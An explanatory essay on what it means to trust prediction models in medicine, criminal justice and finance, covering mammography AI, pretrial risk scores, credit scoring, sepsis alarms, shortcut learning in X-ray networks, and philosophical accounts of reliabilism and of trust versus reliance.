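# What it means to trust a deep learning model in medicine, criminal justice and finance

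## Prediction models in medicine, criminal justice and finance

A prediction model is a formula or computer program that uses facts about a case to estimate something unknown, such as whether a breast X-ray shows cancer, whether a defendant will return to court, or whether a borrower will repay. Hospitals, courts and lenders use such models in high-stakes decisions, where errors can seriously harm a person's health, liberty or livelihood. Some of these models are deep learning models, which are neural networks with many layers, but many others are far simpler. Developers fit a neural network's parameters (its adjustable numbers) to data, and the fitted network then turns an input such as a scan into a prediction.

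People often debate whether to trust these tools, but they mean different things by trust. Some mean that the model is usually right. Others mean what a patient feels towards a good doctor, or a willingness to let the model decide. Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, surveyed the philosophical literature and found trust "remarkably difficult to define" even between two people. The question also changes with the kind of model and with who is harmed by its mistakes, and both differ a good deal between medicine, criminal justice and finance.

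### A network that reads mammograms

Transpara, a commercial product of ScreenPoint Medical, is a deep learning model for breast cancer screening. Its input is four X-ray images, two views of each breast. According to *Assessing the robustness of AI lesion risk scores at different exposure settings*, the software searches the images for tiny calcium deposits and soft-tissue lesions and gives each suspicious region a score from 1 to 100. A proprietary look-up table then converts the highest region score into an exam score from 1 to 10. An exam score of 1 to 7 means low risk, 8 or 9 intermediate risk, and 10 elevated risk, according to *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis of the cost-effectiveness*, a study of AI-assisted mammography by Lyth, Gialias and colleagues (2025).

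In traditional screening, two radiologists read every mammogram, according to Lund University's account of MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial of about 106,000 women. In the trial's AI group, two radiologists read only the exams that the software scored 10, and one radiologist read the rest. The software also marked suspicious spots for them. Linköping University Hospital, which adopted Transpara in 2021, is more cautious and assigns two readers to exams that score 8 or higher.

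*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of a trial comparing AI-supported screening with ordinary double reading. Radiologists working with the network caught 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% without it, and in both groups 98.5% of women without cancer were correctly cleared. These figures don't measure how well the network performs alone.

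Errors harm the patient most. If everyone misses a cancer, it may surface between screening rounds as an interval cancer. If the radiologists recall a healthy woman, she goes through further tests and some anxious days, and the hospital pays for the tests (about €371 per recall in Linköping, according to Lyth and colleagues).

### A score for release before trial

In the United States, a judge decides whether an arrested person waits for trial at home or in jail. Many courts give the judge a risk score, and a common one is the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). APPR's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020), a guide from the organisation Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, sets out the whole calculation in four pages. The PSA uses nine facts about the defendant's age, current charge, criminal record and past attendance at court. It produces two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing a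 court hearing and one for the risk of a new arrest, and a yes-or-no flag for the risk of a new violent arrest.

For example, a 21-year-old might have a charge already pending at the time of arrest, one earlier misdemeanor conviction and one missed hearing last year. The score for missing court assigns 1 point to the pending charge, 1 to the conviction and 2 to the missed hearing, and the total of 4 converts to a score of 4 out of 6. The score for a new arrest weights the same facts differently, with 2 points for being under 23, 3 for the pending charge, 1 for the conviction and 1 for the missed hearing. The total of 7 converts to a score of 5 out of 6, and anyone with the table can check the arithmetic.

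Each local court system writes its own matrix that matches PSA scores to conditions of release, as APPR's *How the PSA Works* describes, and the judge weighs the result along with other information when deciding whether to release a defendant. If the estimate is too high, a defendant who would have returned to court may be kept in jail. If it is too low, the court may release someone who goes on to harm a victim or miss a hearing. The PSA measures reoffending by new arrests, so it leaves out offences the police never discover and counts arrests of innocent people.

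### A credit score

A credit score estimates how likely someone is to repay a loan on time. A formula computes it from the person's credit reports, and most scores range from 300 to 850, according to *What is a credit score?*, a page from the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). The best-known American score comes from the company FICO. Payment history accounts for 35% of it, debt for 30%, length of credit history for 15%, and new credit and types of credit for 10% each, according to the CFPB's *Understanding credit scores*.

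Lenders use a credit score to approve or refuse an application and to set the interest rate and credit limit. FICO says 90% of top US lenders use its scores. Landlords and insurers use credit scores too, so a wrong score can also affect a person's housing and insurance. An applicant who would have repaid but scores too low goes without the loan or pays more for it. When the score is too high and the borrower defaults, the lender loses money and the borrower is left with a debt they cannot repay.

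### What deep learning changes

Of these three tools, only the mammogram reader is a deep network. Many of the justice and credit tools in use are point scores or regressions, which are statistical methods that give each input a weight and add up the results. The US Department of Justice's 2024 report on AI and criminal justice found that risk assessment instruments commonly use statistical models and that every state appears to use some form of these instruments. The department counts even a simple regression as AI, so a courtroom tool described as AI may be simple enough to calculate by hand. *An AI Taxonomy for Criminal Justice* (Warren, Ballard and Anderson, 2026) also uses a broad definition, but notes a continuing dispute over whether it should include such tools. Sentencing guidelines and inmate risk assessments are decades old and "can be relabeled as AI", according to *Demystifying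 AI in Criminal Justice* (2025).

FICO's 2018 white paper *An evolution in ML innovations that helps both lenders and consumers* describes a credit score built from 13 scorecards, each for a different group, such as people with a short credit history. A typical scorecard has 12 to 20 variables. On an illustrative scorecard, a borrower gets 75 points for having no serious delinquency and 10 if the last one was less than six months ago.

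A deep network has far more parameters than such a table. The PSA's table for missed hearings contains five point values above zero, whereas image networks commonly have millions of parameters. People also chose the PSA's nine features, the properties of a case on which its predictions depend. A mammogram network starts from pixels and learns intermediate features during training, which may not match anything radiologists have a name for. As a result, deep networks are usually opaque, meaning that a person cannot follow or check the steps from input to output.

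Models other than deep networks can also be opaque. According to the R Street Institute (2023), COMPAS, another American justice tool, predicts reoffending from categories such as family and employment, but its maker treats the specific factors as proprietary. A defendant therefore cannot check the score, even if the mathematics behind it is simple. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, also disputes the common assumption that linear models (roughly, regressions) are always easier to understand than deep networks. A regression with thousands of inputs is too big for anyone to hold in mind, and if a regression needs heavily processed inputs to perform well, its weights have no plain meaning.

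Whether a deep model predicts better than a simpler one depends on the data. FICO trained a neural network and a boosted-tree model (thousands of small decision trees added together) on the same credit files as its scorecards. It compared them by the chance that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The scorecards and the network both reached 0.901, and the trees reached 0.905. In a simulation, the tree model also lowered the scores of 9.2% of consumers after they paid off debt. FICO sells scorecards and the test is eight years old, so it is weak evidence about the best a network could do today. Still, a network probably has little to add when the data are payment records already organized in a table. A mammogram is an image, which a person or a model has to read before its contents can be put in a table.

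### Counting a model's errors

Developers fit a model on a training set, which contains cases whose outcomes they already know. The training set for the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) had about 750,000 cases from 300 jurisdictions, according to the University of New Mexico's *A Revalidation Study of Bernalillo County's Public Safety Assessment*. Developers then measure the model's performance on a test set of cases not used in the fitting. Lipton notes that they usually split one collection at random, so the test cases closely resemble the training cases. Cases from a new place are a harder test. PRA's *Public Safety Assessment in Pennington County* (2025) checked the PSA on 4,570 cases from that South Dakota county.

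A Norwegian study provides real counts for most of the other terms. Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, ran Transpara on 117,709 past screening exams. Radiologists had found cancer at screening in 737 of them, and another 200 were followed by an interval cancer within two years. Treating a score of 10 from the newer software version as a prediction of "cancer" makes the errors visible, although hospitals do not use the score that way.

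| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score 10 | 778 | 11,827 | 12,605 |
| Score 1 to 9 | 159 | 104,945 | 105,104 |
| Total | 937 | 116,772 | 117,709 |

Accuracy is the share of all predictions that are right, here 89.8%. Only 0.8% of cases are positive, a share called the base rate, so a model that always answered "no cancer" would be 99.2% accurate without finding any cancers. The 11,827 healthy exams with a score of 10 are false positives, and the 159 cancers with a lower score are false negatives. Because cancer is so rare, about 94 of every 100 exams with a score of 10 show no cancer, even though that group contains 83% of all the cancers.

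Moving the cut-off reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Lowering it so that a score of 8 counts as "cancer" would reduce missed cancers from 159 to 77, but triple false alarms to 36,366. Statistics alone can't determine which cut-off is better, because that depends on how bad a missed cancer is compared with a needless recall, and on who bears the consequences of each.

Base rates matter in court too, since most people released before trial attend their hearings and stay law-abiding, as APPR points out. But courts and lenders can rarely identify their false positives, so a count like the Norwegian one is much harder to make. A judge who detains a defendant never learns whether that person would have come back, and a bank that refuses an applicant never learns whether they would have repaid the loan. Screening programmes mostly avoid this problem because a missed cancer eventually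 appears in a cancer registry.

A score is also not yet a probability. Calibrated probabilities match observed frequencies: of the cases with a predicted 70%, about 70% turn out positive. A Transpara score of 10 does not mean that cancer is certain, or even likely. In the Norwegian data it went with cancer in 6.2% of exams, and scores of 1 to 7 went with cancer in about 0.1%. A calibrated model would report those percentages. (Lyth and colleagues call Transpara "calibrated" in another sense, namely that its makers set the bands so that roughly 10% of exams fall into each.)

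Those bands also hint at distribution shift, a difference between the cases a model was trained and tested on and the cases it is used on. In Norway, the older software version put 12.2% of exams into band 1 and only 5.0% into band 2, a gap too large to be chance with so many exams. The exams came from two centres that used a single make of X-ray machine, which may be part of the reason. Distribution shift is built into lending because lenders observe repayment only for the people they accepted. FICO warns that a model trained on those people will probably underestimate the risk of the people they turned away.

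### What people want when they want trust

Lipton, a machine learning researcher then at the University of California, San Diego, came to the subject of trust sideways. In 2016 many researchers were calling for interpretable models, models that people can understand, and some of them gave trust as the reason. Lipton asked what they meant by it and found several candidates:

- Trust may be confidence that the model will perform well, in which case good accuracy should be enough and understanding the model would add nothing.
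- It may be a feeling of ease with a model that one understands, even if the understanding serves no obvious purpose.
- It may be confidence that the model will do well at the real objective and in the real setting, where these differ from the ones in training.
- Or it may be comfort in relinquishing control to the model, which depends on which cases it gets wrong as well as on how many.

Lipton illustrates a gap between training and real objectives with a model that forecasts crime so that police can decide where to send officers. Someone may trust the model's forecasts but not trust it to account for racial bias in the arrest data, or for its own role in sending more and more officers to the same streets.

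People can also trust everyday tools in some of the four senses but not in others. A judge can add up a PSA score on paper and feel comfortable with it without knowing whether the weights suit the local population. A radiologist can be confident in how screening with Transpara performs because of the MASAI results, but cannot follow any step of the network's calculation. The hospital in Linköping has given up some control by dropping the second reader for images with low scores, though a person still looks at every image.

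## Trust as confidence that a model is reliable

Of the four senses of trust that Lipton found, confidence that a model will perform well is the easiest to check, since anyone with a test set can measure performance. It also supports an argument that nobody needs to understand the model. Lipton puts the argument in one conditional sentence and does not endorse it. Spelled out, it goes like this:

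1. To trust a model is to be confident that it will perform well.
2. Enough measured accuracy justifies that confidence.
3. So a model that is accurate enough is trustworthy, and understanding how it works would add nothing.

If this is right, a hospital can choose a model for reading mammograms by its test results, even though no radiologist can follow its calculations. But the argument works only if "perform well" means the same thing throughout. A test compares a model's predictions with the recorded outcomes of some past cases, whereas a patient or defendant wants to know whether the model will serve its purpose in their own case.

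### Accurate forecasts and over-policing

Lipton's example of police forecasting shows how much the two can differ. Suppose that two neighbourhoods each have 100 offences a month, and that police record one in ten under normal patrols and one in five when patrols are doubled. Past records happen to show slightly more crime in the northern neighbourhood, so the model forecasts more crime there and the police double their patrols in that area. The next month, they record 20 offences in the north and 10 in the south. These records match the forecast and are added to the training data for the next forecast. The model looks excellent on an ordinary test, yet people in the north are now twice as likely to be caught for the same conduct.

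These numbers are invented, and Lipton gives no data from a real police force, so the example doesn't show how often this happens. It is still a reason to doubt that trust is just confidence in performance, because a person could be sure of the forecasts and still refuse to trust the model.

A defender of the argument can reply that this model doesn't perform well, because it was meant to help reduce crime fairly and it only predicts police records. That seems a reasonable use of "perform well". But then the model's measured accuracy doesn't show that it performs well, because the test only measured agreement with police records. A better test would be hard to build. Lipton points out that hiring software should pick productive people while also being ethical and legal, but that developers usually can't optimise ethics and legality directly.

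Credit scoring has a milder version of the problem. People who want a better score can ask for higher credit limits, which lower the share of available credit they use but don't make them more able to repay. If enough people do this, Lipton notes, the score may lose some of its predictive power.

### Pneumonia patients with asthma

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large research project from the mid-1990s that tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models the project could train. On one dataset, a network had an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes. AUC measures how well a model ranks patients by risk, where 0.5 is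 guessing and 1 is perfect.

The researchers also tried a rule learner, which was less accurate but produced rules that people could read. One rule was that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. This was true in the data because hospitals usually sent such patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have denied asthma patients the care that was keeping them alive.

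An ordinary test could not have caught this. The asthma patients in the test set had received the same intensive care as those in the training set, so the model was correct to predict a low risk for them. Correcting the rule would, if anything, have worsened the model's test results.

The researchers decided against the neural networks. Nobody had found the asthma rule inside one, but the researchers inferred that the networks had learned it too. They knew how to remove it, for example by retraining without asthma patients, but they worried that the networks might have learned similar patterns they didn't know about, perhaps one for pregnant women. They used logistic regression instead, which had also learned that asthma lowers risk but let them correct the weight by hand.

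The problem came from the patient records, so a modern network trained on them would have the same gap in its evidence, even though neural networks have changed enormously in the thirty years since. Caruana and colleagues later took one of the datasets, with 14,199 patients, and trained a model that shows the effect of each feature as a graph. The graphs showed the asthma pattern again, along with suspicious drops in predicted risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. The model had an AUC of 0.857, slightly better than logistic regression at 0.843, so on these data people did not have to give up accuracy to see the problem.

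Whether the asthma rule is an error depends on how the model is used. In the slides *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) called the unrepaired model correct for a health insurer, who wants to know what will happen to patients under the care they normally get. A doctor deciding whether to admit someone needs to know what would happen without that care. The accuracy figure that gives the insurer good evidence is therefore dangerous for the doctor to rely on.

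### Hospital markers in chest X-rays

The pneumonia networks used patient records from the 1990s. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, tested a deep network on chest X-rays. Their 158,323 images came from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a hospital network in Indiana. They trained the network on images from NIH and Mount Sinai, then tested it on new patients from those two places and on the Indiana images.

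| Test images | AUC |
|---|---|
| Mount Sinai and NIH together | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| NIH only | 0.733 |
| Indiana | 0.815 |

The network did much better on the two hospitals together than on either one alone because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of the NIH images. A model that ignores the lungs and ranks every Mount Sinai patient as riskier than every NIH patient gets an AUC of 0.861 on the combined set. A network can easily tell the hospitals apart. When the researchers trained one to identify the source of an image, it was right for more than 99.9% of the images from both hospitals.

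That does not prove that the pneumonia network was using the hospital as a clue, so the researchers tested this with sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Each set had the same overall rate of pneumonia, but the cases were split differently between the hospitals. When both hospitals had the same rate, the network did about equally well on new patients from those hospitals and on patients from Indiana. When one hospital had roughly ten times the rate of the other, the network's score rose on new patients from the two hospitals but not on patients from Indiana.

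The table suggests that the network learned to recognize the disease as well as the hospital, since it still beat guessing by a good margin within each hospital. People sometimes retell the study as if the network had learned only the hospital. The test on the combined data could not separate the two, and someone who saw only its result of 0.931 would have had far too much confidence in the network.

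The study is from 2018, but the problem persists. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) reviews work on networks meant to detect a collapsed lung that instead respond to the chest drain, a tube doctors insert to treat it. Such a network does well on patients whom a doctor has already diagnosed, who need it least. The paper also describes a comparison across four large public X-ray collections in which no network design performed consistently well on new data. The failures came mainly from the data, so a better architecture probably won't fix them.

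### A sepsis alarm in hundreds of hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better if doctors treat it early. Hundreds of US hospitals used a model from Epic, an electronic health record software company, that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. The original version was a regression, not a deep network, but its details were proprietary.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The model's AUC was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported between 0.76 and 0.83. At the alert level examined, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis (67%) while raising alerts on 18% of all stays. Only about 12 of every 100 patients it flagged had sepsis. The alert added little for most of those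 patients, because only 183 of them had not received timely antibiotics.

Epic and the University of Michigan researchers were partly measuring different things. According to the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, the researchers did not think Epic had made a mistake in its analysis, but they thought its definition of sepsis, which was based on billing codes, was too imprecise to be useful to doctors. A hospital that read "AUC 0.83" in a brochure could not have known how much that figure depended on the definition.

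Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, pooled 22 outside studies of Epic's prediction tools, with more than 2.3 million patients. Their results for the five tools with more than one study were:

| Epic tool | AUC reported by Epic | Pooled AUC in outside studies |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis, version 1 | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.65 |
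| Deterioration on the ward | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| End-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 |

The deterioration tool performed almost exactly as Epic said it would, so vendors' figures are not always inflated. But a buyer who had only Epic's figures could not have known that this tool would perform better than the end-of-life tool, for which Epic reported better results.

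Epic released a second version of the sepsis model in 2022, built from many small decision trees and adjusted to each hospital's past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) evaluated it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. Its AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, in line with or better than Epic's own figures, and it outperformed the old version in all four systems. False alarms remain common. With the cut-off set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 74 to 87 of every 100 flagged patients did not have sepsis. As of August 2025, more than 100 health care organisations were still using the original model.

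### London's defence of accuracy

In 2019 the ethicist Alex London argued against requiring that people be able to understand the models used in medicine, a requirement these cases could be used to support. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they used lithium for mood disorders without knowing why it helped. Medicine's theories about why treatments work are often incomplete, and some have been badly wrong. London concluded that careful testing is a better guide than a plausible explanation, and that it makes more sense to require evidence that a model is accurate at the specific task it will be used for.

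This view fits the cases above fairly well. Researchers found that the sepsis model was poor by comparing its alerts with what happened to patients, without examining how it worked internally. Testing the X-ray network on the Indiana images revealed its weakness in the same way. In both cases the original tests were inadequate, and better tests corrected the assessment.

The asthma rule is a harder case for London's argument. To discover it by testing outcomes, a hospital would have had to follow the model's advice and send asthma patients home, and some would probably have died. Reading the model's rules revealed it without putting patients at risk. The comparison with drugs also works only if someone runs the trial. The Swedish mammography trial is the kind of evidence London has in mind, but hundreds of hospitals started using the sepsis model without comparable evidence. A model's inputs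 also vary with each hospital's X-ray machines, laboratory routines and record-keeping, while a drug contains the same chemical everywhere.

### Computational reliabilism

Philosophers have tried to explain more exactly why someone can be justified in believing the output of a process they can't follow. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) reports the usual definition of such a process, which the philosopher of science Paul Humphreys gave in 2009. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, meaning the ones that matter for justifying the result. The same process can therefore be opaque to a judge but clear to a statistician, and it may become clear to the judge later.

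Humphreys compared large computations with mathematical proofs. A mathematician is justified in believing a theorem because they can go through its proof line by line, skipping the trivial steps and checking the important ones. Nobody can do this with a large computation, if only because it has too many steps and runs too fast. Humphreys concluded that computational science would have to give up on transparency and look for another kind of justification.

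Juan Durán and Nico Formanek proposed computational reliabilism in 2018, for computer simulations. It adapts reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. People who trust their eyesight are justified even if they know nothing about the retina. The current definition, which Durán (2026) gives in *Beyond Transparency*, is that a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if a reliable algorithmic system produced it. A reliable system is one whose outputs are true, or good enough for the purpose, most of the time.

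Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, applied the theory to medicine. They illustrate it with an imaginary program that calculates chemotherapy doses: staff are justified in trusting a dose because the program that produced it is reliable. They also quote a more formal statement from Durán and Formanek, which amounts to this:

P(next results are trustworthy | the process is reliable) > P(next results are trustworthy | the process is unreliable and was right so far by luck)

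*Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025), a preprint of the later chapter, treats reliability as a propensity, a standing tendency to get things right. A track record is only evidence of that tendency. Two programs can have the same perfect record, one because it works and the other by chance. Only the first can be relied on for the next patient, and a hospital cannot tell from the record alone which one it has.

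The rest of the evidence comes from what Durán calls reliability indicators. Durán and Formanek listed four: checking the program against known solutions and experimental data, testing whether results hold when the model's assumptions change, the history of similar software, and expert knowledge. Durán now sorts them into three broader types.

- **Technical performance** covers accuracy and error rates, how the developers collected and cleaned the data, and whether the program copes with changed conditions. It also includes lessons from past failures, such as the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine whose poorly tested software gave patients overdoses.
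- **Scientific practice** concerns the ideas built into the program. If software sorts people into healthy and unhealthy, someone has to decide what "healthy" means, and the decision should make sense to people who know the subject.
- **Social construction of reliability** means that other people get to examine the program and argue about it. Clinical trials, replications and public debate all belong here.

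On this theory, a radiologist can be justified in believing a mammogram score without following any of the network's steps, because large validation studies and a randomised trial support it.

Durán wants more than accuracy, and a face-reading network shows why. In 2016 the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a network on about 1,850 identity photos to separate criminals from non-criminals, and reported an AUC of 0.954. (Durán takes this to mean it classified about 95% of faces correctly, but AUC measures ranking, so the share classified correctly could differ.) When they retrained it with randomly assigned labels, accuracy fell to 48%, so the original network had found some real difference between the two groups of photos. But there is no known connection between crime and the distance between someone's eyes. Durán concludes that the network does well on technical performance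 but fails on scientific practice, so its outputs justify no belief about who is a criminal.

Computational reliabilism does not rescue the argument from accuracy, because it keeps the idea that one can trust a model without looking inside but drops the idea that a good test score is enough. It is less clear whether the theory provides a usable replacement. Durán and Jongsma admit in *Response to our reviewers* (2021) that their list of indicators is incomplete and has no fixed order of importance. A hospital therefore cannot use the theory to decide whether a model with excellent accuracy, a doubtful definition of sepsis and no trial is reliable.

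Durán and Jongsma argue that software for explaining an opaque model is usually opaque too, so it only moves the problem, and they say their theory does not require transparency. But later in the paper they call transparency necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing that a black box is reliable. These two claims about transparency are hard to reconcile. A weaker claim, that insight into a model is one useful indicator of reliability among several, fits their theory better and also fits what happened with the asthma rule.

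Even when doctors are justified in believing an algorithm, they still have to decide what to do. Durán and Jongsma imagine a reliable algorithm that warns of an infection in a premature baby. Two doctors believe the warning and want to keep the baby safe, but one gives antibiotics at once and the other waits for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects.

### Rare but serious errors

Humphreys himself came to think that reliabilism was the wrong theory for neural networks. His objection, from a 2020 talk that Durán reconstructs, is about what he called statistically insignificant but serious errors. These errors are too rare to affect a model's success rate but very bad when they happen.

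Durán's example is a face-matching program that helps police identify suspects. Suppose it has made 100,000 matches, all correct, and then wrongly matches an innocent person. Its success rate is now 99.999%, and a reliabilist who counts only frequencies has no reason to consider it less reliable. Humphreys says the error can be grounds for no longer judging the program reliable, however high the rate. The danger is greater when there is no DNA or other evidence that could expose the error, and the match alone determines who is found guilty.

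An example is the Ariane 5 rocket, which destroyed itself about 37 seconds after launch in 1996. Its guidance software came from the Ariane 4, where it had always worked. The new rocket flew differently, and the value for its horizontal velocity grew too large for the space the software had set aside to store it.

Humphreys gives no rule for deciding which errors are serious, and seriousness could matter for two reasons. First, an absurd mistake can show that a program was never doing what people thought, as when an image classifier calls a husky a wolf because there is snow in the picture. Its earlier successes are then weaker evidence that it is reliable. Second, a mistake can do great harm. Wrongly accusing someone is terrible even if the program made an ordinary mistake, like confusing two people who look alike. That mistake is little evidence of how often the program is right, but the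 harm is a good reason to demand a much higher success rate before anyone acts on a match. Durán treats the whole problem as one about justified belief, but the harm seems to explain more of why the face-matching case is disturbing.

Durán agrees that the objection is a real challenge, and answers it with four conditions for keeping, suspending or changing one's judgment after a serious error:

- Run the program again on similar input. If the error does not come back, it was probably a random fault, which Durán calls epistemic bad luck, and the program can keep its good name. If it does come back, something is systematically wrong.
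- Treat reliability as conditional on circumstances. A face-matching program that works on bare faces may fail on people in surgical masks. Users should then suspend their trust until the masks come off or the developers fix the program.
- Keep relying on an indicator only until a better one comes along that would undermine the belief. Someone who judged the criminal-face network by its facial measurements should switch to indicators based on actual theories of crime, and give up the belief if it fails them.
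- Let the relevant community debate the output and overrule the other indicators if need be. NarxCare, an American program that scores patients for misuse of prescription drugs, flagged a woman named Kathryn because her pets' prescriptions were under her name. A doctor who checked her medical history could have found this out.

Rerunning the program is weak protection against the mistakes that deep networks typically make. Once trained, an image network normally gives the same answer to the same image every time. If it confuses two faces, it will do so again on the second run. The test will correctly classify that error as systematic, but it will classify nearly every other error the network makes the same way. Rerunning is better suited to detecting faults in hardware or timing.

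Making reliability conditional works when people know which conditions matter. Everyone can see a mask, but nobody could tell from the X-ray network's score on the combined test set that the score depended on the mix of hospitals. The Ariane engineers did not realise that the new rocket's flight path would affect the old code. Similarly, people can replace an indicator only with a better one that someone has already thought of.

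Community scrutiny might have helped Kathryn, but it brings back the human checking that the program was supposed to make unnecessary. Durán concedes this, calls it a partial return to a human-centred theory, and would reserve such scrutiny for critical cases, such as a patient flagged for drug misuse. Scrutiny of flagged cases covers false alarms but doesn't help a patient whom the sepsis model never flags, because nobody knows there is an output to check.

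How well the reply succeeds depends on what Humphreys was claiming. If he meant that a program can never be called reliable after one serious error, as Durán reads him, then Durán has the stronger argument. By that standard no doctor is reliable either, and it would be strange to discard a program over a fault that someone has found and fixed. But the conditions are mostly useful for deciding what to think after an error has happened. They give a hospital or court little help in judging whether a program that has done well so far will make such an error in the future. Durán acknowledges that the conditions probably don't cover every case.

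Filling this gap by testing takes a large number of cases. If a program handles 3,000 test cases without a serious error, its true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, a program that handles a million cases a year would make about 1,000 serious errors. To bring the limit down to 1 in 100,000, testers would need about 300,000 cases without a serious error.

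### Which cases to count

Durán says that NarxCare was reliable for all other cases, just not for Kathryn's. Every model is reliable if you leave out the cases it gets wrong, so a claim of reliability needs a range of cases fixed in advance, on grounds other than the model's success. The philosopher Stefan Buijsman has argued that reliabilists need a method for choosing this range. In the preprint, Durán borrows the phrase "an appropriate range of cases" from the philosopher William Alston but does not say what makes a range appropriate.

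The choice can change the result a great deal. The X-ray network's AUC was 0.931 for both hospitals together and 0.733 for the NIH alone. Among the studies that Patel and colleagues pooled, one research team found that the original sepsis model's AUC ranged from 0.54, barely better than guessing, to 0.72 across nine hospitals. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, which could most use a good alarm.

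A model's measured accuracy also depends on what counts as one case. The sepsis model produces a new score every 15 minutes, so a researcher can check whether it ever raised the alarm during a patient's stay, or whether each score was right at the time. For the second version of the model, Wong and colleagues (2026) found AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92 when counting by stay and 0.72 to 0.83 when counting by score. The lower figures will be closer to the experience of a nurse who has to respond to each alert. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* criticises earlier studies for often using only one of these methods, and notes that published AUCs for the original model range from 0.47 to 0.83.

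The range does not cover every patient. The second version gives unreliable scores in the first hour if there is no blood count yet, so Wong and colleagues followed Epic's advice and ignored those scores. They therefore had to leave out patients who developed sepsis within that hour and had no blood count. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan, so the AUC of 0.82 there fairly describes the model's performance only on the remaining patients.

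The obvious choice is to judge a model's reliability in the hospital where it will be used, for the patients and the decision it will be used for. Wong and colleagues recommend that every hospital test the sepsis model on its own patients, and the large differences between hospitals are a good reason to do so. Durán also accepts that a program may be reliable only locally, and gives the example of IBM's Watson for Oncology, whose treatment advice often conflicted with that of local doctors when hospitals in Denmark and South Korea tried it.

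But the narrower the range, the fewer cases there are to test on. The Indiana set had 3,807 X-rays and only 39 showed pneumonia, so the network's true AUC there could plausibly be anywhere from 0.745 to 0.885. A hospital that wanted a separate figure for women over 80 with heart failure might have two or three positive cases a year. It would have to rely on evidence from other patients, and statistics would be little help in deciding which of them were similar enough.

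## Whether a model can be trusted or only relied on

If a mammogram network has done well in trials and in a test on a hospital's own patients, the hospital has strong reasons to expect it to perform well. Many philosophers would say that these are reasons to rely on the network but not to trust it. Reliance means acting on the supposition that someone or something will perform as expected. These philosophers think trust is reliance plus something more, which may be possible only between people.

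Annette Baier, whose 1986 article *Trust and Antitrust* shaped the modern debate, illustrated the difference between trust and reliance with the example of Immanuel Kant. Kant took his daily walk so punctually that his neighbours in Königsberg could set their clocks by it. They relied on him, but he had promised them nothing, so they could not have accused him of letting them down if he had stayed at home one day.

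*Limits of trust in medical AI* (Hatherley, 2020) uses two examples to distinguish trust from reliance. Stan, a burglar, has watched Jane leave her house at nine and come back at seven every Monday for a month, and he plans to break in next Monday while she is out. He relies on her to keep to her routine, but it would be odd to say that he trusts her to. Brendan, who has a chronic illness, both relies on and trusts the family doctor he has had for 15 years. When his pain gets worse, he makes an appointment, confident that she will help.

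Baier distinguished trust from reliance by whether a failure can feel like betrayal. When an alarm clock fails, its owner is disappointed, whereas a patient might feel betrayed if his doctor stopped caring about him. The test has exceptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* describes parents who lend the family car to a teenager they half expect to misuse it, hoping to make the teenager more responsible. If the teenager does misuse it, the parents will probably feel disappointed rather than betrayed. Most philosophers still treat betrayal as a sign of trust, and they disagree mainly about what makes betrayal possible.

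### What trust might add to reliance

Baier thought that trust adds goodwill to reliance. A trustor relies on the other person's goodwill towards them, and not just on that person's habits or fear of punishment. Karen Jones added in 1996 that the trustor expects the other person to be moved by the thought that someone is counting on them. Betrayal can then be understood as finding out that the other person never had this goodwill.

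Nguyen's *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* reports Onora O'Neill's counterexample of a patient who trusts a doctor simply for being professional and expects no goodwill at all. The case fits breast screening well, since a woman may never meet the radiologists who read her images. She can trust them to look carefully without supposing that they have any feelings about her. Jones at first understood goodwill broadly enough to include conscientiousness, but she later worried that this made it a "meaningless catchall" and gave up the account. Relying on someone's goodwill is not enough for trust either, since a con artist relies on the victim's goodwill without trusting the victim.

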